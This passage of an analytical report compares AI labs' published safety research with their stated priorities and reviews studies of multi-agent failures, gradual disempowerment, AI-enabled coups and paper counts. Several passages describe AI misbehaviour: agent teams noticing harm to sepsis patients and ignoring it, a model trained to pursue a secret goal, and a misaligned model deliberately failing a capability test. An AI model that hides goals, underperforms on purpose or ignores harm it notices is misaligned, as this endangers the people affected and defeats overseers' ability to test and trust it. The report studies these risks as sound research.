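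The researchers chose these goals so that no program could meet both. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Even a program that made no false alarms would have to treat 27 people, at an average cost of

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

A program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14. The share of cases caught therefore showed how much the agents favoured safety over cost.

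Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each arrangement. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable, the team's programs missed 16 to 17 more of the 28 patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

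On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across the five models. The main cause seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer looked after its own part, so teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient records. When an agent in a team did notice that the program was missing patients, it was less likely to try to fix the problem. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points.

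This explanation is plausible but not conclusive. The AI that labelled the agents' behaviour knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. On the news task, the explanation held consistently only for Opus 4.7. An attack carried out by a swarm of agents may also be a real example. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence so far that any agent in the swarm tried to report or stop the attack.

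Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work, and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this raised the teams' scores by 32 points, to above the single agent's level. A developer can put both measures in the agents' instructions, so neither needs a new institution.

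This failure is also hard to classify. Google DeepMind calls harm structural only if no change to a single system would have prevented it, but in this case giving one agent a new role prevented much of the harm. The agents that noticed the harm and ignored it might count as misaligned, but a lab that tested them individually would probably have found nothing wrong.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that work for different people. In 77 scenarios, it compares one coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each person has an agent and the agents can message each other. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

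| What the users share | Separate agents | One coordinator | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for research | 30% of the best possible result | 64% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for adding code before a release | 81% | 92% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| A full clinic calendar | 70.5% of urgent cases handled properly | 84.3% | Stricter booking instructions (95.3%) |
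| A group order or booking | Honoured one user's special request about half as often as the coordinator | Baseline | Blocking payment until the agent has read its messages |

The causes also differed. With the research budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, 82 per cent acted at some point when four shared a budget, but only 25 per cent did when sixteen shared one. In the group bookings, the problem was timing. The agent that paid had almost always been sent the special request, but it had the message in front of it when it paid only 47 to 67 per cent of the time.

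Google DeepMind is therefore right that these problems need separate solutions. A lead agent greatly improved the use of the research budget but did almost nothing for group bookings. When the researchers reran bookings that Opus 5 teams had got wrong, 47 per cent succeeded with a lead and 46 per cent with no change. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73 per cent. But these solutions were instructions and software checks, which a developer or a booking site's owner could add.

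Institutions matter more when nobody is in charge, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that there may be no lead when strangers' agents happen to meet. Some governments have started to work on this. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) offers the Australian government a framework for agents that work across several organisations.

Developers also have an unusual kind of influence, because agents that run on the same model tend to react alike. Persuading one human driver to take another road barely affects traffic, but retraining a model changes how every agent that uses it drives. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents and people received the same traffic warnings. In one mixed group, people's journeys averaged 44 minutes and agents' journeys averaged 80.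 In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), identical agents that saw the same evidence often all made the same choice, so the group got less work done. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will increasingly train agents as groups, which would give developers still more influence.

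Labs already pay for some of this research. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the sepsis study and *Worse Together*, and Anthropic staff co-wrote both. The company also runs its own experiments. In one, described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and at first they didn't know about one another. Paliskara and colleagues cite this work as evidence that agents with incompatible goals can easily start a turf war.

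### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none tried to seize power.

The argument is that governments and companies serve people partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need their work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose wages and, with less to spend, lose influence as customers. A company that keeps its human staff out of principle may lose out to a competitor that replaces them.

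Governments would face similar pressures. A state that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to one funded by oil, which can more easily ignore its citizens. Even dictators need soldiers and police, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, while automated forces might not refuse.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits and sharing the money, an obvious remedy, could just move the problem. Suppose a worker who used to pay $8,000 a year in tax loses their job and instead receives $25,000 a year from the state. The state no longer depends on the worker's taxes, and the worker, who now depends on its payments, is in a weaker position to object if it postpones an election.

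The main dispute is whether people would stop this gradual loss of control in time. Kulveit and colleagues doubt it, because companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and growing prosperity could hide the loss of control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption is questionable, because people who lose their jobs early will still have votes and may use them to restrict AI while governments still need their support.

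Google DeepMind names gradual disempowerment among its structural risks, and its reason for leaving the subject out is convincing in this case, since no company can make a state depend on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the problem, but they suggest research a lab could help with, such as measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend unsupervised.

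### Work that labs do outside their plans

Labs publish some research on how AI affects the economy. In February 2025, Anthropic started an Economic Index that sorts anonymised conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2023 that language models could affect at least a tenth of the work tasks done by about 80 per cent of American workers. Such studies show where people use AI or could use it, but not whether people still make the important decisions.

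The labs also study whether AI systems could have interests of their own. Google DeepMind's plan lists AI consciousness as a structural risk, because people would need to decide how to treat conscious machines, but leaves structural risks out of its scope. Even so, an index of 240 Google DeepMind safety papers includes work on AI consciousness and personhood, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. Anthropic started a research programme on model welfare in 2025 and later gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations.

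If a lab's safety plan leaves out a subject, that is weak evidence that the lab ignores it. But work outside the plan usually has no published goal or deadline, so outsiders would find it hard to notice if the lab cut it back.

### When the developer intends the harm

Google DeepMind defines both misuse and misalignment as harm that goes against the developer's intent. If a developer deliberately builds a harmful system and the system obeys, the resulting harm fits neither category. It doesn't fit the other two categories, mistakes and structural risks, either: the harm is intended, and it isn't structural if the developer alone could have prevented it by behaving differently. Shah and colleagues give no specific reason for this gap.

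*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) describes a risk that the categories leave out. Coups have usually needed many people's cooperation, but AI could do much of those people's work. The leaders of a company or government might make AI systems loyal to themselves, build in secret loyalties, or keep the most powerful systems for their own use. Better alignment could increase this risk, because plotters want systems that reliably follow their orders.

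One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human coup could also help a misaligned AI take power, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems and could not easily ask other people to keep those systems under control. If so, even a developer concerned only with misalignment has a reason to consider the risk of a coup by its own leaders.

Some alignment research would help detect a hidden loyalty. Shah and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked several teams to find it. The teams that succeeded relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. Outside auditors would probably need access to this data too, and a developer with something to hide would have a strong reason to refuse.

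A company can guard against a rogue engineer with ordinary security, but guarding against its own leaders is much harder. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes an AGI Futures Council made up of senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. Safeguards against misuse by leaders would have to restrain some of these same people. Anthropic's August Risk Report does at least address the subject, and argues that the danger from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

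A developer can also cause harm that it foresees but does not want. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Suppose ten companies each accept a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent. Calling such a catastrophe an accident would wrongly suggest that nobody could have foreseen it.

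### Whether misuse and misalignment are separate problems

Richard Ngo, who did the underlying research at OpenAI, goes further and suggests dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo argues that the distinction made sense while AI was a tool. As AI systems become agents, a person will misuse one by telling it to do something harmful by itself. After that, events may look the same as if the AI had chosen the harmful goal.

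Ngo thinks the technical work overlaps too. A lab needs many of the same tools to watch for suspicious users and suspicious models. A model that has secretly turned against its developer resembles one that an intruder has tampered with, because in both cases some rare input may completely change the model's behaviour.

The categories may also hide more important differences. If the main worry in biology is terrorists, it makes sense to keep powerful models from the public. But if the main worry is states, which will have such models anyway, public models might do more good by helping defenders. Both cases count as misuse, but they could lead to opposite policies.

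Ngo would instead plan around "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to gain power illegitimately. It often wouldn't matter whether the people or the AI systems were in charge. This category would cover the coup plotters whom Google DeepMind's definitions leave out. It fits ordinary crime less well, since a fraudster who wants $500 isn't trying to gain power. Ngo also admits having no clear way to classify the coalitions.

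Google DeepMind keeps misuse and misalignment as separate categories because it expects them to need different remedies. Checking customers' identities can keep a criminal away from a model but doesn't change the model's own goals, which better feedback in training may improve. The same test result can also mean different things for each category. A model that fails a hacking test probably can't help a criminal much, but a misaligned model might have failed on purpose.

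Each side is right about a different stage of an incident, because the cause matters little while the incident is being stopped but matters afterward. Suppose an AI agent starts to empty a company's bank accounts. The bank should freeze the accounts whoever is to blame. The company then needs to know whether an employee gave the order. If so, it can dismiss the employee and keep using the model, but if the agent acted by itself, every other copy of the model is suspect. Labs could therefore share more of their detection and emergency work between the two categories, and keep separate teams to work on the causes. OpenAI has already moved in this direction by requiring protection against both categories of risk because it rated Astra Critical.

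### Research that looked too slow

Google DeepMind wanted protections it could use at short notice, so its plan leaves out agent foundations, the science of deep learning, and formal methods (mathematical proofs of what a system will or won't do). In the plan, Shah and colleagues also put off problems specific to superintelligence, because a remedy is much easier to design once researchers know which abilities cause the danger.

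Postponing research on a danger is sensible only if the warning comes early enough to finish the work. If researchers can foresee a danger three years ahead, they can postpone a two-year project but not a ten-year one. Google DeepMind answers that AI will speed up safety research. If it makes the work five times faster, a ten-year project would take two years.

Progress in mathematics gives this answer some support. Paliskara and colleagues mention that OpenAI used a large number of agents working together to produce its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Agent foundations and formal methods are largely mathematical, so they may have become much easier to pursue since 2025. But somebody still has to decide what to prove. A proof that a model will never deceive its users needs a mathematical definition of deception, and if that definition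 leaves out misleading silence, the model could meet it and still mislead people.

Shah and colleagues' decision to put off research on the science of deep learning is harder to defend. They are least sure about whether training gives a model a harmful long-term goal. That depends partly on the model's inductive biases, the tendencies that lead it to learn one goal when several would fit its training equally well, and understanding those tendencies is a central aim of that research.

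Shah and colleagues deferred work on goal drift partly because AI was poor at the kind of learning that the ARC-AGI puzzles test. That reason has also weakened. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025 on ARC-AGI-2, a later and harder version of the puzzles. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. A high score doesn't show that a model's goals will change as it learns, but the case for starting work on goal drift is now much stronger than when the plan was written.

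## Comparing published research with stated priorities

A lab may have few researchers studying a risk named in its plan and others studying risks the plan omits. Outsiders can't observe this work directly, but they can count the labs' publications. Several groups have done so, and their results depend heavily on what they counted.

### How to count

A count takes six steps.

1. Choose a time window. It should start some months after the lab stated its priorities, because the first papers to appear will reflect older decisions.
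2. Collect the papers, and decide what makes a paper the lab's own. It might need a first author from the lab, or any author at all.
3. Decide which papers are about safety.
4. Assign each one to a category, ideally the same categories in which the lab stated its priorities.
5. Compute each category's share.
6. Compare the shares with the priorities.

Suppose an invented lab says that misuse and misalignment matter equally to it, and then publishes 80 safety papers in two years. If p is a category's share and n is the number of papers, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

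1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Category (invented data) | Papers | Share | Margin of error | Share after moving ten papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 44 | 55% | ±11 points | 42.5% |
| Misuse | 20 | 25% | ±9 points | 37.5% |
| Mistakes | 10 | 12.5% | ±7 points | 12.5% |
| Structural risk | 6 | 7.5% | ±6 points | 7.5% |

Misalignment leads misuse by 30 points. The margin for a gap between two shares p₁ and p₂ of the same total is

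1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)

which is 18 points here, so a critic could fairly say that the lab has favoured misalignment.

Suppose ten of the misalignment papers study models that break their rules when a user keeps pressing them. The person who sorted the papers put these under misalignment because the model disobeys its developer. Someone else might put them under misuse because a user causes the failure on purpose. Moving all ten would shrink the gap to 5 points, with a margin of 20, and the gap would no longer support the critic's claim, even though nobody had found a new paper or corrected a mistake.

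The margin of error measures only sampling error, assuming the 80 papers are a random sample from a larger body of work. If they are everything the lab published, there is no sampling error, and the uncertainty is about how to classify the papers and what the lab kept private.

The simple formula also fails when a category has no papers, because it gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval works better for small counts. For 0 papers out of 80, it gives a range of 0 to 4.6 per cent for the underlying share.

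### Eighty papers from 2022 to 2024

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server for papers that appeared on a company's site or had a first author who worked there. They included only technical research on building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They found 80 papers and assigned each to one category.

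Because some research stays private, the paper also considers what each kind of work would do for a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

| Category | Papers | Share | Companies' incentives, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Strong for methods that already make products more helpful, weaker for debate |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Helps with hiring; gains for products are indirect |
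| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Strong, since it opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Strong, but companies may prefer tests that are easy to pass |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Weak, since remedies may make agents less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Strong if the methods work |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Weak, since any benefit is far off |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Moderate; also helps with privacy law |
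| Model organisms (models built to show a dangerous trait) | 1 | 1% | Weak, since findings may invite regulation and lawsuits |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Mixed; nobody knows whom to blame for a failure |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 | 0% | Weak; little publicity value |

The count fits what two of the labs had said. OpenAI built its 2022 plan on human feedback, the largest category. Anthropic announced its "big, risky bet" on interpretability in 2023, and it wrote 12 of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues give the total in that category as 17 in one passage but list 19 papers. The 17 may come from an earlier version of the study, which missed some papers because of a coding error. With either total, Anthropic wrote well over half. Delaney and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's history and values explain this better than commercial incentives do.

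The same count is harder to use for checking whether labs study misuse as much as misalignment, because its categories describe techniques rather than risks. Only unlearning, with 3 per cent of the papers, is mainly a remedy for misuse. But robustness includes defences against hostile users, and safety evaluations include tests of whether models help with weapons. If all three categories count as misuse research, its share rises to 26 per cent. The count doesn't cover structural risk, because Delaney and colleagues excluded research on the settings in which people use AI.

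"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" predicted that three subjects would progress slowly without money or effort from governments, charities or universities: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. This was too pessimistic about the first two. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both training models to have suspect motives in order to study them, and Anthropic staff had co-written two studies of agent teams. Safety by design has done worse. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan left out two parts of it, agent foundations and formal methods.

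The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety was also misleading when it was published. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among agents. Delaney and colleagues explain that such work fell outside their sample for reasons such as having a first author from another organization or a title without any of their search terms.

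### A wider definition of safety

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined instead whether companies study the harm that products cause once people are using them, and reached a less flattering conclusion. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then used a model to sort these into eight categories.

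Credit for each paper was divided among its authors, so a company with two of the four authors got half a paper. By this measure, safety made up about a sixth of the companies' papers and an eighth of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

A separate keyword search found subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright in 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers. The companies had about 8 papers on misinformation and 9 on medical settings, while the universities had 53 on each. The companies had only 6 on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and neither group had any on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Labs had named some of these risks themselves. OpenAI, for example, tracked persuasion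 as a catastrophic risk until April 2025.

The 4 per cent is a share of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. It can't be converted into a share of safety research, because many of the papers that matched the keywords weren't about safety. The comparison with universities is more informative. The companies' overall share is two percentage points lower than the universities'.

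Strauss and colleagues also compared citations, which measure influence better than paper counts do but depend on a few famous papers. They credit OpenAI with 17,709 citations but note that their data seem to lack its main paper on InstructGPT, which had about 13,000. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters.

They blame the gaps partly on commercial pressure, since a company has little reason to publicise harm done by its own product, and partly on a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of everyday damage. A lab could agree that it puts catastrophes first and deny that this is a fault. Google DeepMind's plan, for example, deliberately covers only severe harm. Counting papers can show that a lab neglects hallucinations in legal advice, but whether that is a mistake depends on which harms deserve the lab's attention.

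### Research at conferences

The largest recent count of published research, Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), covers the whole field and doesn't separate out the labs. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers and overtook AI ethics papers in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72 per cent were about interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training. Only 28 were mainly about scheming, tests of dangerous capabilities, biological risk or control, although these are the dangers that frontier labs stress in their frameworks.

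Silva's conclusion that research on catastrophic risk is almost absent from the conferences goes too far, because each paper was counted under only one main subject. A paper on finding deception inside a model would probably count as interpretability, even if its authors wrote it because they feared a catastrophe. Labs also publish many of their tests of dangerous capabilities in reports on new models, as Google did for Gemini 3 Pro, and never submit them to a conference.

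Silva's main concern is racial harm. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race in their abstracts, and none named Black communities. Most frontier safety frameworks also have no threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it. These results partly reflect Silva's choice to use the narrow meaning of safety found in those frameworks and to classify most research on social bias as ethics. Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment covers some discriminatory models, so a count based on it might have classified some of that research as safety.

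Silva also checked how authors described the harm, to avoid relying on the labels alone. Only three of the 254 papers focused on race described the harm in terms of safety. Some of the others were about safety measures, such as filters for toxic language that work badly for speakers of African American English.

Silva is unusually open about how reliable the sorting is. A second language model agreed with the first on 98 per cent of papers about whether to keep them as safety or ethics research. The two agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether that subject was central to a paper, though they would have agreed on about 65 per cent by guessing, because 77 per cent of the papers were labelled central. Where the models disagreed on any of the labels checked, one of the study's authors sided with the original label in 73 per cent of cases. Silva also reports Wilson intervals, but notes that they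 don't account for labelling errors.

### Counts for each lab

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimates the share of each lab's published research that is about safety. Finke used a language model to classify 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index by their titles. The estimated share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic.

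Readers soon pointed out that Finke's result for Anthropic omitted the company's separate Alignment Science blog, where it publishes many of its safety posts. Another reader objected that all three labs keep most of their work on improving language models private, whereas Google DeepMind publishes its research in other sciences. Including that research makes DeepMind's safety share look small, but the share doesn't show how work on Gemini is divided between safety and capabilities.

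A lab's safety share can also fall while its output of safety research stays the same. If a lab publishes ten safety posts and ten others one year, then ten safety posts and thirty others the next, its safety share drops from 50 to 25 per cent. Finke acknowledged this, suggesting that Anthropic's product teams may just have started publishing more, and described the analysis as an accurate measurement of something with a doubtful link to the real question.

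Arb Research's review of 2025 lists selected outputs for each company: 21 for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI and 6 for Meta. Ranking the labs by these numbers would be a mistake because the Google DeepMind entry counts the 145-page plan as one output and the blog post announcing it as another.

The entry is more useful as a test of Google DeepMind's priorities. The plan covers both misuse and misalignment, but only one of the 14 titles, on the cybersecurity threats of advanced AI, is mainly about misuse. Another covers jailbreaks and flattery. The entry also mentions a team that works on refusal training, resistance to jailbreaks and banning abusive accounts, so Google DeepMind evidently did more about misuse than the list of papers shows. It published some of that work later, including the January 2026 study of probes for Gemini.

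### The AI Safety Index

Expert judgement is an alternative to counting. The best-known example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition, published in July, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. They also surveyed all nine, and five responded, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

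Seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed descriptions of each grade. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
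| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. In the previous edition, from December 2025, Anthropic had the best score in every area, and OpenAI got a C+ overall.

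OpenAI's fall to a C may mean very little, because it scored 2.28 and a C+ begins at 2.3. If four experts graded an area and one had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by 0.04, enough to keep the C+. The institute doesn't publish individual grades, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

The index also provides little evidence about whether research matches priorities. Published safety research is one of four indicators under existential safety, so with equal weights it would account for about 4 per cent of a company's overall grade. Google DeepMind got the lowest existential safety grade of the three, although it had published the most detailed research plan. Other indicators measure different things, including policy positions, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it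 is safe.

The experts' harshest criticism was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with that finding. Anthropic had already defended its change when it rewrote its policy in February. The index also mentions American allegations that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have military ties, which both companies deny.

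The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little, and it can't judge how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely describe their protections. A secretive company may therefore be safer than its grade suggests, but outsiders have little reason to assume it is.

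### What the counts miss

Unpublished work is the largest gap in this comparison, and it is probably spread unevenly across the risk categories. A paper on interpretability reveals little that is sensitive, but a paper on a misuse filter may help people get past it, and one on a lab's security could help thieves. Delaney and colleagues therefore expect robustness research to be especially likely to stay private. If the invented lab above had 30 private projects on misuse, misuse would account for 50 of its 110 projects (45 per cent) and misalignment for 40 per cent, the reverse of the critic's original complaint.

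Papers also differ greatly in how much work they take. If each of the invented lab's 44 misalignment papers took one person two months and each of its 20 misuse papers took six, the lab spent 88 months of work on misalignment and 120 on misuse. Computing power can matter more than the number of papers or the time spent on them, since one training experiment may cost more than a dozen theoretical papers. A count of papers by OpenAI's Superalignment team would not have revealed that the team had trouble getting computing power.

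Publication also lags behind research, so it will be months before any count of papers reflects the work of the staff Anthropic moved to safety in November 2026. Much of their work, such as fitting a classifier into a product, may never become a paper.

The two methods treat outside work differently. Suppose a Google DeepMind researcher advises four students and is the last of five authors on their paper. Delaney and colleagues would normally leave the paper out, while Strauss and colleagues would credit the company with a fifth of it. If the researcher advised the students but was not an author, neither method would credit the company. Google DeepMind's safety team advises many outside projects, so this advice could be a substantial part of its influence.

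There would be no target to compare even a perfect count with, because none of the three labs has said what share of its safety research should go to each risk. The invented lab was easy to criticise only because it had promised to treat two risks equally. But equal concern doesn't have to mean equal numbers of papers, because one problem may need ten years of research and the other mostly engineering.

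Counts of published papers are better for finding gaps in research than for judging proportions. If several studies using different search methods find no papers in a category, any lab that says it is worried about that risk should explain the gap.

### What labs could disclose

A lab could fix most of the problems with this comparison by publishing one page a year. For each category of risk in its plan, the page would list the number of full-time staff, the share of safety computing power, and the number of projects, including how many the lab kept private. A line might read: misuse, 60 staff, 30 per cent of computing power, 40 projects, 25 of them unpublished. None of these figures would help an attacker. The lab would also state its intended shares for the following year, so that readers could compare the plan with the result.

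The comparison would need rules for classifying work that serves two purposes. The ten ambiguous papers in the example would be less of a problem if the lab published its own classification, with a second category where one applies, and let others reclassify the papers. A separate line could cover outside projects that the lab's staff advised or paid for.

Unless someone checked the figures, they would be no more reliable than Anthropic's grading of its own safety goals. The outside assessors who now have access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal systems could check them without revealing any private project, if the companies asked them to. Such a check would also help enforce the minimum safety budget that Williams and Freund suggested.

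Strauss and colleagues propose a different kind of disclosure, in which companies give researchers records of how deployed systems behave while protecting users' privacy. Approved academics would see limited samples, auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies would get some legal protection in return, much as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions. Researchers could then compare a lab's priorities with the harm its products cause, which they can't do by counting papers.
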